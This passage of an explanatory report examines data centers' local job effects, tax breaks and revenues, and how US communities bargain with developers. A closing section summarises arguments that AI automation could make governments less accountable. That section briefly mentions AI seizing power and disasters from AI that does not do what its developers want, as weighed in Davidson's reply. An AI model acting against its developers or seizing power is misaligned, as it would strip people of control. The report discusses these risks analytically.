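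Informing residents about government revenue can make up for some of the effect of taxing them, but probably not all of it. If taxed residents demand more because they learn from the bill that the government has more money, officials could get part of the same effect by mailing each household an annual statement of royalties received and spent. The statement would do much less if residents demand more because they resent losing money they once held. None of these experiments compared such a statement with a real tax of the same size.

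Who receives the information also matters. In Cabo Delgado, telling only the leaders made matters worse, and a report that reaches only the mayor's office could do the same. Somebody must be able to act on the information. Colombian voters could not vote their mayors out, but a national agency that did not depend on those towns for money could remove them, and it did so more often when royalties were high.

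## Jobs and taxes from data centers

A large data center can bring a county a lot of tax revenue but few jobs, much as offshore oil did for towns on Brazil's coast. Bahar and Wright (2026) estimate in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* that a typical hyperscale campus, built by a cloud or AI company for its own workloads, costs $500 million to $2 billion and employs 50 to 200 people on site.

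Virginia has more data centers than any other American state. In the year to June 2024, operators there reported investing about $32 billion and adding 1,197 net new jobs, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That comes to about $27 million per job. Operators probably spent some of the money replacing old servers at existing sites, which creates hardly any new work.

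Data centers are close to being enclaves in terms of jobs and purchases, but some counties collect far more tax from them than districts usually collect from mines.

### Built data centers and canceled ones

Companies look for places with spare power, cheap land and fiber-optic cable, and many of these places are already growing. Comparing a county that has a new data center with an ordinary county can therefore overstate the jobs the data center added. A county where a developer announced a data center and then canceled it is a better comparison, because developers wanted to build in both places for the same reasons. Suppose employment grows by 12 percent in a county with a new data center, 11 percent in a county where the project was canceled, and 8 percent in an ordinary county of similar size. The data center's true effect is probably closer to 1 percentage point than to the 4-point difference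 from the ordinary county.

In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, revised in 2026 with a larger sample, Bahar and Wright made this comparison using about 1,500 facilities, 52 canceled projects, and employment and wage records from 2003 to 2024. Over the first decade after a large data center opened, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. Both industries are small in most places, so a typical county gained only about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change. Home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent, or $8,000 to $20,000 on a $400,000 house, which benefits owners but makes homes less affordable for buyers.

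Telecommunications jobs grew around hyperscale campuses, which need fast connections and people to run them, but not around colocation facilities, where a landlord rents space to companies that may have no staff nearby.

Cavalcanti and colleagues made a similar comparison using dry oil wells in Brazil, but whether a well is dry is largely a matter of luck, while people cancel data centers for reasons that may be related to the local economy. If residents of a prosperous suburb defeated a project, their county might have grown faster than the others anyway, and the comparison would understate the gains from data centers. If a developer withdrew because the local economy was weakening, the comparison would overstate them. With only 52 canceled projects, a few unusual cases could also shift the results.

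Even 100 to 200 jobs can matter in a small town. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, which has 7,000 people, expects 150 to 200 jobs from data centers, according to Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. The jobs will help the town more if more of them go to its residents.

### Larger gains near cities

Other researchers have found bigger effects. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, tracked employment in counties before and after their first data center opened and compared it with employment in similar counties that had none. Employment in the host counties eventually rose by about 3.5 percent on average, but nearly all of the gain was in metropolitan counties.

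Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried another way to deal with the problem that companies choose where to build. They predicted each county's data center growth from its distance to old fiber lines and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. When the industry boomed abroad, counties with these advantages should have attracted more data centers, regardless of their own economic conditions at the time.

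| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright | Places with data centers and places where developers canceled them | About 100–200 more in a typical county | No change |
| Yue and Zeng, metropolitan counties | Similar counties without data centers | Up 4.1% | Up 5.5% |
| Yue and Zeng, other counties | Similar counties without data centers | Negligible change | Negligible change |
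| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with more or less of the expected growth, 1995–2020 | Up 3.9% for each 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue | Total wages up 5.9% for the same rise |

When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties within the same state, their employment estimate fell to 2.6 percent and could have been due to chance. They have since switched to a method based on terrain and access points to the fiber network, and still find gains in employment and wages.

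A single data center probably can't explain the largest estimated job gains. In a metropolitan county with 100,000 jobs, a 4.1 percent gain would be 4,100 jobs. Bahar and Wright cite research in which each new high-tech job supported about 2.5 others in local services, so a data center with 200 staff would account for about 700 jobs, including its own staff. The other 3,400 would have to come from construction, more data centers, or growth that would have happened anyway. Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years.

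The studies also count different things. Bahar and Wright's estimate of 100 to 200 jobs seems to cover only the industries closest to data centers, so it may leave out electricians and restaurant workers whom the other studies include. But the different comparison groups probably explain more of the gap, especially for wages. Pay may also have risen in the places where developers canceled projects, in which case the data centers did not cause the increase.

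Data centers bring the smallest measured gains to rural counties, yet Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) reports that most new projects are going there. In Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, Yue and Zeng explain that rural data centers often employ fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county. A separate study by the economist Michael Hicks found no measurable effect on total employment in Texas.

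Residents may also pay more for power. Yue and Zeng estimate that, in the areas where they could isolate the effect, electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened. Alvarez and colleagues found a smaller increase in the first version of their paper, and it disappeared when they compared counties within the same state.

### Two kinds of tax break

American states and counties subsidize data centers mostly through tax breaks. A sales-tax exemption lets a company buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. Any company that meets the conditions set by the state legislature can claim the exemption, usually again each time it replaces its servers. To qualify in Virginia, a company generally has to create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

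A property-tax abatement reduces the yearly tax on land, buildings or equipment, usually for a fixed number of years. Local governments often grant abatements one project at a time, giving up money that would have gone to their own schools and services.

Exemptions can become very expensive because their cost grows with the industry. When Virginia renewed its exemption in 2016, officials expected it to cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year, according to *Virginia data center tax exemption* by The Commonwealth Institute, which campaigns against the exemption. By 2025 the yearly cost was about $1.9 billion. Brookings gives a 2025 figure of $1.6 billion, which probably leaves out the local part of the sales tax. The state legislature's auditor found that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit.

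LeRoy (2026), in *'Community Benefits' from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*, estimates that tax breaks for data centers currently cost Georgia $2.5 billion a year and Texas $1 billion. LeRoy directs Good Jobs First, which campaigns for stricter rules on business subsidies. He reports that states recover only 9 to 48 cents of every dollar in these tax breaks through other taxes. Such estimates depend heavily on how many companies would have come without the tax breaks. If all of them would have, the state gains nothing by offering them.

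### What Loudoun County collects

Loudoun County, a Virginia suburb of Washington, claims the world's highest concentration of data centers. Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* that the county expects $1.3 billion in tax from them this year. That is roughly $3,000 per resident. Rizer (2025) reports in *Workloads Watts Where They Land*, a presentation from the county's economic development office, that data centers provide 38 percent of general fund revenue and occupy less than 3 percent of the land. Counting only local taxes, their share is 45 percent in the current budget, according to the *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by the Loudoun Coalition, a civic group.

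Most of this depends on a high tax on equipment. Loudoun charges $4.15 per $100 of value on servers, compared with $0.805 on homes and other real estate. The real estate rate was $1.285 in 2012, so the owner of a $750,000 house now pays $3,600 less a year than at the old rate. But home values have risen, and Blue Ridge Leader, a local newspaper, reports that the average homeowner's bill will rise by about $141 in 2026.

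County officials say they receive about $26 in tax for every $1 they spend on services for data centers, according to Columbia Gorge News. That ratio leaves out the cost of new power plants and lines, which electricity customers across a much wider area pay for.

Loudoun County's tax revenue from data centers is less secure than it looks because servers lose value quickly. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) explains that the county has had to keep approving new data centers to maintain this revenue, and that residents increasingly object. The county has set up a stabilization fund, which it will fill mostly with data center taxes.

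The Loudoun Coalition wants the county to go further by using some of the money to reduce debt and relying more on homeowners for revenue growth. Rentier-state theory predicts that people will watch the budget less closely when someone else pays for it, but at least some Loudoun residents are watching closely enough to argue that homeowners should pay a larger share. Unlike citizens of most oil states, though, they still get a property tax bill every year.

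Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, raised its tax on data centers after many companies had already built there. It increased the rate on computer equipment from $2.15 per $100 of value in 2023 to $3.70 in 2024 and still expected investment to grow (Prince William County, 2025). *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget* (April 2026) announced a further increase, from $4.15 to $4.50, and a lower rate for real estate. This looks like the obsolescing bargain, even though companies could in principle put their next servers in another county. They would need to find a site there with enough power and fiber, which may cost more than the tax.

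### One campus, two governments

Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, represents an investment of over $2.5 billion and has more than 300 permanent jobs, according to Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*. That is about $8 million per job. The taxes on a single site are harder to determine, partly because governments often keep them confidential. Virginia's tax department, for example, may not publish figures that would identify a business.

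The Virginia rates make it possible to estimate what a campus of this size would pay in Loudoun. The estimate assumes that servers make up $1.5 billion of the investment, and land and buildings $1 billion. It also assumes that the county values servers at 50 percent of their cost in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment | $2.5 billion |
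| Permanent jobs | 300 |
| Investment per job | $8.3 million |
| Property tax paid, first year | $39 million |
| Property tax paid, fifth year | $14 million |
| Property tax paid over five years | $134 million |
| Sales tax forgone on the servers, at 6 percent | $90 million |

Loudoun County would do well. If the 300 workers earned $100,000 each, the first year's tax would exceed their payroll, and some of them would spend their pay in other counties. Most of the forgone $90 million would have gone to the state, so taxpayers in the rest of Virginia would bear much of the cost of a project that mainly benefits Loudoun. A mining district is usually in the opposite position, because it lives with the mine while the central government collects the tax.

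If the county abated half of its property tax for five years, it would give up $67 million itself. By the fifth year, its revenue would fall to about $7 million unless the company had bought new servers. New servers would restore the county's revenue but cost the state another $90 million in sales tax.

### Whether tax breaks decide where companies build

Bahar and Wright found that state incentives amount to about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, but 62 percent in counties with colocation facilities, where tenants rent space for their servers. At those rates, a $1 billion hyperscale campus would get $20 million, while a $100 million colocation facility would get $62 million. The colocation rate may be so high because tenants' servers can qualify for tax breaks, while the investment figure mainly covers the landlord's building.

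A discount of 2 percent is unlikely to decide where Amazon or Google builds. Power supply is the main constraint on site choice, according to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), and Bahar and Wright say that few counties meet all the technical requirements. This scarcity lowers the company's fallback in the bargaining formula, so a county with spare power should be able to ask for more. Incentives probably matter more to colocation landlords, whose facilities bring the fewest jobs. States may therefore be paying hyperscale companies to build where they would have built anyway, and paying landlords for very few jobs.

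In 2026, Virginia's Senate wanted to repeal the exemption, while Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House of Delegates wanted to study the effects first, according to Virginia Business. The state kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use. The tax could raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*.

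That is less than a third of what the exemption costs. But unlike a tax on servers, the new tax doesn't shrink as the equipment ages. A data center that draws 100 megawatts continuously would owe about $9.6 million a year. Like a mining royalty, the tax doesn't depend on the company's profits.

### Brazil and Ireland

Governments outside the United States often have to rely on forecasts. In July 2026, the consulting arm of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data center would bring R$25 billion in investment, about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones, according to *Data Centers* (2026). Scala Data Centers, which builds data centers, was one of the two firms that commissioned the study. The estimate works out to about R$13 million ($2 million to $3 million) in investment per permanent job, far less than the $8 million per job at Meta's campus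 in Nebraska.

Much of the gap probably comes from the method. The forecast uses an input-output model, which estimates the jobs that the project's spending will create at suppliers and in local shops. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes how such models multiply spending by fixed ratios of jobs to dollars and by an assumed share of local purchases. If the model assumes that 30 percent of supplies are local and the true share is 10 percent, it will predict three times the actual number of local supplier jobs.

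Virginia's legislative auditor credited data centers with 74,000 jobs in the state, mostly from construction, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC study on data centers highlights positive impacts to Virginia economy*. The construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building.

*Data Centers* also argues that these buildings shouldn't be judged by their own payrolls, since the computing they provide supports work elsewhere. That is a fair point about Brazil's economy as a whole, but this work helps the host town less, because a bank in São Paulo can use the servers without employing anybody near them.

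Ireland relies more on taxing profits. Data centers used 22 percent of its metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. American technology companies pay large sums in Irish corporation tax, mainly because they record profits from international sales in Ireland, and they employ thousands of people in offices there. Most of that tax revenue depends on where the companies choose to book profits, so the government could lose it even if every data center stayed.

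## How communities bargain over data centers

Few residents near a data center work there, so they can't get much by threatening to strike. But the company needs permission to build, and electricity and water to operate. In 2026, American communities withheld these far more often than before, usually to keep a data center out and sometimes to get better terms.

### What a community can withhold

Communities most commonly bargain through zoning rules, which set what owners may build on each piece of land. If a zoning code treats a data center like any other commercial building, a developer who meets the written standards can build without the council's approval. Many local governments now require a special permit, which means a public hearing and a vote that the developer can lose. Others have declared moratoriums, temporary bans that give officials time to write such rules.

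*Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, covers 42 local measures on data centers, including 23 zoning ordinances and 14 moratoriums. The collection isn't complete, but 33 of the measures date from 2026, six from 2025 and two from 2024.

Utilities can also bargain with technology companies. *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a contract between Microsoft and Black Hills Energy, a utility that serves Wyoming. The contract let the utility draw on Microsoft's backup generators when demand was high, which postponed the need for a new power plant. Very large customers in Wyoming must now bring or pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Towns usually have only indirect influence over such contracts because utilities negotiate them.

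In some places, voters can also act directly. In June 2026, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved the first local ban on data centers to pass by ballot. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent voted to require public approval before the city offers a data center developer any tax incentive. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, wanted a referendum on a 2,614-acre zone that the county had approved for data centers, but the state's supreme court blocked it, holding that zoning ordinances are not open to referendum and that the question was unclear.

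### How much opposition there is

In an Economist/YouGov poll of nearly 1,600 American adults, about two-thirds opposed new data centers in their communities, according to NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026). In another poll, cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, 70 percent opposed one nearby, and respondents found gas plants, wind farms and nuclear plants much more acceptable. By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

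Counts of affected projects differ by tracker. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter (*Q1 2026*). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's second-quarter figures as 45 projects and $68 billion. Both totals include delayed projects. Another tracker, Relae, counted only projects that stopped and found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, with a combined value of $64 billion. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and that developers withdrew the other five.

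These totals may overstate what communities prevented. Developers often look at several sites for one project, so a data center that one county turns away may open in another. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked planned projects against more than 300 local moratoriums. SemiAnalysis found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to face delays. The audit left out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027.

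Both findings can be right, because the audit covered moratoriums, while most of Relae's cancellations came from permit denials and developers' withdrawals. Many moratoriums also apply to places where nobody has proposed a data center. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida that acted before any specific project arrived. These moratoriums don't delay any current project, but they may lead future developers to build elsewhere.

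### The November 2026 votes and new laws

On November 3, 2026, U.S. voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election tracker Ballotpedia, lists five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, also rejected four rezonings that would have opened land to data centers.

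Some Ohio communities set conditions for building. Grove City now requires a public vote on developments that cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. Perry requires financial guarantees from hyperscale developers that want certain tax breaks. In Ashville, voters rejected the outline the village was using to negotiate with a developer before officials had finished making the deal.

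In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters sided against data centers and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the ballot measures. But nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results probably overstate opposition in the average town.

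The election put more pressure on officials. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that six days later, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its data center moratorium to June 2027. In Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers supply much of the budget, NPR found that Democrats on the county board were split. Juli Briskman, who wants to slow construction, is running in next year's primary against the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, who defends the tax revenue.

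States have moved more slowly. Thirty-eight offer tax incentives for data centers, and lawmakers in at least 28 of those have introduced bills to tighten the incentives, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium by executive order, pausing permits for new hyperscale data centers. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that other governors were hesitant to follow.

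The US House has passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to pay for the electricity they use, though regulators could still reject the idea (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). After the election, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

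### Towns that want the project

Jay, Maine, was a paper mill town until its mill closed in 2023, and a developer wanted to put a data center on the site. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers, without an exemption for Jay. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed a version that exempted the project, and the legislature did not override the veto.

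In the bargaining formula, a town that has lost its main employer has a poor fallback, so even a modest offer can look good. Other Maine towns were under less pressure. In November, Maine voters approved three local moratoriums and a partial ban, and Hollis scheduled its own moratorium vote for December 8. A statewide ban would have let towns that could refuse a data center decide for a town that felt it had to accept one.

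Clarksville, Arkansas, also went against the national trend. Its council had authorized up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm was already building, and residents collected 425 signatures to force a vote on each of two ordinances. Voters approved the bonds on December 1 (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). In deals like this, the town formally owns the project and leases it to the company, which makes an agreed payment instead of the usual property tax. The town usually doesn't lend its own money. The vote was about this arrangement, and construction could have continued whatever the result.

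The one exception on November 3 was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. A large data center was already under construction there too. Voters may be more willing to accept a project once the money has started to arrive, or they may think it's too late to stop it, but two small towns are too few to show which explanation is right.

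### What the agreements contain

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises payments or conduct in return for local consent. Few of the agreements for data centers were easy to find. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists searched for them and initially found eight. One, from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was complete and publicly posted under the name "community benefits agreement". The group could get some of the others only through public records requests, according to its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements, most of which go by names like "development agreement".

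| Place | Main payments promised | What the local government gives up | If the developer breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million to two funds, plus $250,000 for planning | No tax break in the agreement | Time to correct the breach, then court in some cases |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Up to $18 million over 20 years | A 70% property tax rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million | 60 days to correct it, then the city can suspend, end or enforce the deal |
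| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over 10 years, plus $5 million for a fire station | Most of the tax on equipment for 25 years | 30 days to correct it, then mediation before a lawsuit |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million, mostly to the sheriff and emergency services | About 75% of most taxes on equipment for 15 to 20 years | Extra payments if the developer misses its job targets |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects | The right to change zoning rules during construction | 60 days to correct it, then arbitration before a lawsuit |

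Cedar Rapids shows why the size of the payment can mislead. The developer, QTS, promised to invest at least $750 million. The city expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax over 20 years, of which it would rebate about $529 million. The betterment fund would return at most $18 million, a little over 3 cents per dollar rebated. The city would still keep roughly $470 million in tax, which is a good result if QTS would not have come without the rebate but a poor one otherwise.

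The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a developer's payment to the community should at least equal what the developer saves from a tax abatement. If the abatement saves $90 a year for ten years, the payment should be at least $900. By that standard, Lancaster's agreement is much better than Cedar Rapids', because Lancaster's $20 million doesn't replace taxes the agreement gives away.

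Lancaster also got limits on how the developers run the two campuses. They may use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day, must recycle their cooling water, and have promised to use only clean energy. A letter of credit, a type of bank guarantee, secures the money. Other promises are looser. The agreement sets no decibel limit on noise, and the city can demand a noise test only once every two years. The agreement also left the hiring rules and the disposal of old electronics to plans that the developers would write later, when the city would have less to bargain with.

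Frederick County's negotiators won a noise limit of 55 decibels, where zoning would have allowed 70. The developer also promised to cut the site's drinking water allowance by four-fifths once a recycled water system is ready, and to publicly support a future state tax on data center equipment. St. Louis negotiated an agreement with no tax breaks. The developer there would pay $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million, though some terms may still change.

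Job promises are weaker. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the ten agreements has binding employment terms, but its summaries describe penalties in three of them. El Paso, Texas, can reduce the tax rebate if the developer creates fewer than 50 jobs. Warrenton's developer must create 70 jobs paying an average of at least $100,000, and St. Louis can collect damages if hiring falls short. These penalties may be enforceable, but the job targets are so low that meeting them would barely change a town's labor market.

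### Who can enforce them

Cities and counties signed most of these agreements. Under ordinary contract law, a resident who didn't sign an agreement usually can't sue to enforce it unless it clearly gives residents that right. If the council decides not to pursue a breach, perhaps because it wants the company's next building, residents have to persuade or replace the council. At Mary River, by contrast, the Inuit's own association had signed the agreement and could take the mining company to arbitration.

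Community groups can sign agreements with developers too. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) gives the example of Bayview-Hunters Point in San Francisco, where local coalitions won affordable housing from a developer, along with millions of dollars for housing assistance and job training. A city has to be more careful, because if it attaches excessive demands to a permit, the developer can claim that the city has taken its property without compensation.

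Some contracts give the local government little it can enforce. Pima County, Arizona, can't sue its developer for many kinds of damages or ask a court to make the developer keep its promises, and the developer decides whether to make the payments it projected. In most of the agreements, the developer can transfer the contract to an affiliate or a buyer with little or no say from the host government. Lancaster and Frederick County require the new owner to take on the obligations. Several people the Federation of American Scientists interviewed knew of no data center that had closed, so the clauses about cleaning up after a closure remain largely untested.

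Several agreements also limit what the public can do later. In DeKalb, Illinois, new ordinances don't apply to the project unless the developer accepts them. In Frederick County, a new rule that restricts the site automatically counts as a breach by the county. Developers want such terms for the same reason mining companies want long tax agreements. A council that accepts them leaves its successors with less leverage.

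### When the company replaces its chips

The obsolescing bargain is less certain for data centers because the company can put each new set of computers somewhere else. Whether replacing the computers strengthens or weakens the host's bargaining position depends mostly on the building and its power connection.

The $2.5 billion campus from the earlier tax estimate has $1.5 billion in servers and $1 billion in land and buildings. When the servers wear out, the company can buy new ones for this campus or for a new one. A new campus would mean spending another $1 billion on land and buildings, or $50 million a year over 20 years, ignoring interest. The host can therefore raise the company's costs by up to $50 million a year before moving becomes cheaper. That is almost twice the roughly $27 million a year in property tax that the company would pay on average for such a campus in Loudoun. The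 host can ask for more if the company would have to wait years for power at another site, but very little if the company already has a half-empty building in the next county.

Replacing chips therefore gives the company a chance to leave every few years, but a scarce power connection makes leaving expensive. Prince William County did not expect less investment as a result of its tax increases, which is some of the best evidence that host communities keep real leverage. The new chips may also need more electricity than the old ones, in which case the company has to return to the utility and perhaps to the council.

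Many hosts have signed away these opportunities to renegotiate. If servers last five years, Festus's 25-year tax abatement covers five generations of them, while the developer's $40 million in payments ends after the tenth year. Clarksville's bond limit is more than eight times the project's reported cost, probably to leave room for later equipment. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments grant tax breaks only if they can renegotiate after five years, roughly the life of the equipment.

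### Good payments and hidden water use in The Dalles

The Dalles, Oregon, where Google runs data centers, shows that a town can make a good deal and still lose residents' trust. The city required the data centers' developers to pay for water system upgrades. Officials said data center revenue held the 2025 increase in water rates to 7 percent instead of 35 percent. By those figures, a household with a $50 monthly bill saves $14 a month.

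But the city blacked out the water quantities in its agreements as trade secrets. Issues in Science and Technology reports that this made residents more skeptical. They could see what they were paying on their bills, but they couldn't check how much of the town's water Google was using or whether it kept its promises. The city had fought The Oregonian newspaper for more than a year over Google's water use before releasing the figures in late 2022. Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

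The Dalles captured tax revenue and had some bargaining power, but its residents had little ability to hold the council accountable. They could vote the council out, but without the water figures they had no way to tell whether it had made a good bargain.

In other places too, officials often sign nondisclosure agreements before talks begin, and NPR found that this deepened suspicion in the places its reporter visited. DeKalb, Illinois, agreed to let its developer review public records requests and remove material before the city answers them. Pima County, however, published answers to residents' questions about noise, traffic, taxes and power bills while under a nondisclosure agreement.

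### Why residents object

One explanation for the backlash is that data centers have few local defenders. In Gary, thousands of steelworkers and the shops they supported gave politicians a reason to avoid offending U.S. Steel. A data center with 100 employees gives them much less reason to avoid offending its owner. On this view, people have always disliked living near noisy industry, but their complaints stayed out of politics when the industry employed many local people.

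The other explanation is that people object to what data centers do to their bills and surroundings. The Federation of American Scientists found the same complaints about noise, water use and rising utility rates across the local measures it reviewed. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door.

Gas plants and wind farms also employ few people once they are running, yet polls show that Americans accept them much more readily than data centers. This suggests that the lack of jobs isn't the only reason people oppose data centers. Noise and pollution don't explain the difference either, since gas plants produce both. Data centers differ from power plants in using electricity that other customers need, which fits the complaints about bills. They also serve an industry that many people fear. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution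 told NPR that the opposition reflects a worry that AI will take jobs or even wipe out humanity, and a sense of having lost control over the technology.

Opposition to data centers seems to depend less on local conditions than it did. Officials told the Federation of American Scientists that residents used to complain about a particular site's noise or how close it was to homes, but that in the past six to twelve months many had come to oppose data centers in general. Some towns have also banned data centers before anyone proposed one, so they aren't reacting to noise from a local site. Studies disagree about whether data centers raise power prices, so people may be blaming them for bills that were rising anyway.

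Support is strongest where people have a reason to want the project, as in Jay. This fits the explanation that data centers with few local workers have few local defenders, though a town that needs jobs may also need the tax revenue. Most likely, concerns about bills and water, along with fear of AI, create the opposition, and the lack of workers leaves few people to answer it. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing otherwise similar projects with different numbers of local jobs.

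### The limits of local bargaining

Small governments are often outmatched by developers. Warrenton, with about 8,400 residents, agreed to issue $85 billion in bonds, or about $10 million per resident. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* describes developers rushing local authorities through closed-door negotiations. Even officials with years of data center experience told the Federation of American Scientists that they had learned about community benefits agreements only in the previous six months, mostly by calling colleagues in other places. States can help by setting a minimum, as Connecticut does by requiring qualifying data centers to negotiate a fee with their host towns.

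Developers can also build elsewhere, and they may need only one willing county. But each town that refuses makes the remaining sites more valuable. In the earlier bargaining formula, a firm that could earn 80 elsewhere gave the community 10 out of 100. If bans in other places lower that 80 to 60, the community's share doubles to 20. Towns that want data centers may therefore gain from moratoriums in towns that don't, unless several willing towns compete for the same project.

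LeRoy doubts that any package of benefits could make up for the strain that data centers put on water, power and farmland, and argues that states should end their sales tax exemptions first. This is a fair criticism of agreements like the one in Cedar Rapids, where the payments are tiny next to the tax breaks, but it applies less to Lancaster. A city council also can't repeal a state exemption, so it may have to choose between a flawed agreement and none.

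Blocking a site gives residents no say over what AI does. A town can limit a building's noise and water use, but it can't set rules for a model trained in Texas and used everywhere. An office in Monterey Park can still replace its clerks with AI that runs in another state. Moratoriums could slow the whole industry if enough places adopted them, but SemiAnalysis expects them to delay only 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the capacity it expects to open in 2027. For people worried about AI itself, a zoning hearing may still be the only place where anyone has to ask for their consent.

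## Whether an automated economy would make governments less accountable

A town can refuse a data center, but it has no say over how the country will pay for schools and pensions if AI takes over much of the paid work. Governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxes from working people, which gives them some influence over officials. According to two arguments published in 2025, this influence would weaken as AI replaced workers.

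### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

In their online essays The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare countries that have highly capable AI with states that live on oil. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they need them. Workers produce taxes and profits, and they can quit, vote or revolt.
2. AI will do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Companies will stop hiring, and governments will get their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI.
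3. Oil and mineral states show what often happens when rulers don't depend on their people for revenue. Many spend little on schools, health care and honest courts.
4. Governments in automated economies will therefore have little financial reason to invest in people, and people without wages will have few ways to make them do it.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect because oil runs out while AI keeps improving, and because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Some critics answer that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree that parents might, but doubt that anyone would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

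In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI fills those roles, this check disappears. Losses in one area also make losses in the others harder to resist. For example, companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby for looser rules, and AI-made news and entertainment may make it harder for voters to organize. People could lose influence in this way even if no AI system tried to seize power and no official intended it.

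Drago and Laine describe two ways to escape the resource curse. Norway controlled its oil money through strong institutions, and other states have built new industries that need their people. The second route looks less promising with AI, because AI could work in the new industries too. Oman's ruler spent more on the population when he faced a revolt, but Drago and Laine give this route less weight because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones might not fear one. They propose developing AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, spreading control of it widely, and strengthening democracy early.

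### Who would lose power

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that people as a whole would lose control. Even without wages, people would still own land, companies and computers and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. Davidson thinks a small group of owners, executives and officials would probably end up with most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing control, even though AI does what its developers want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AI that doesn't do what its developers want.

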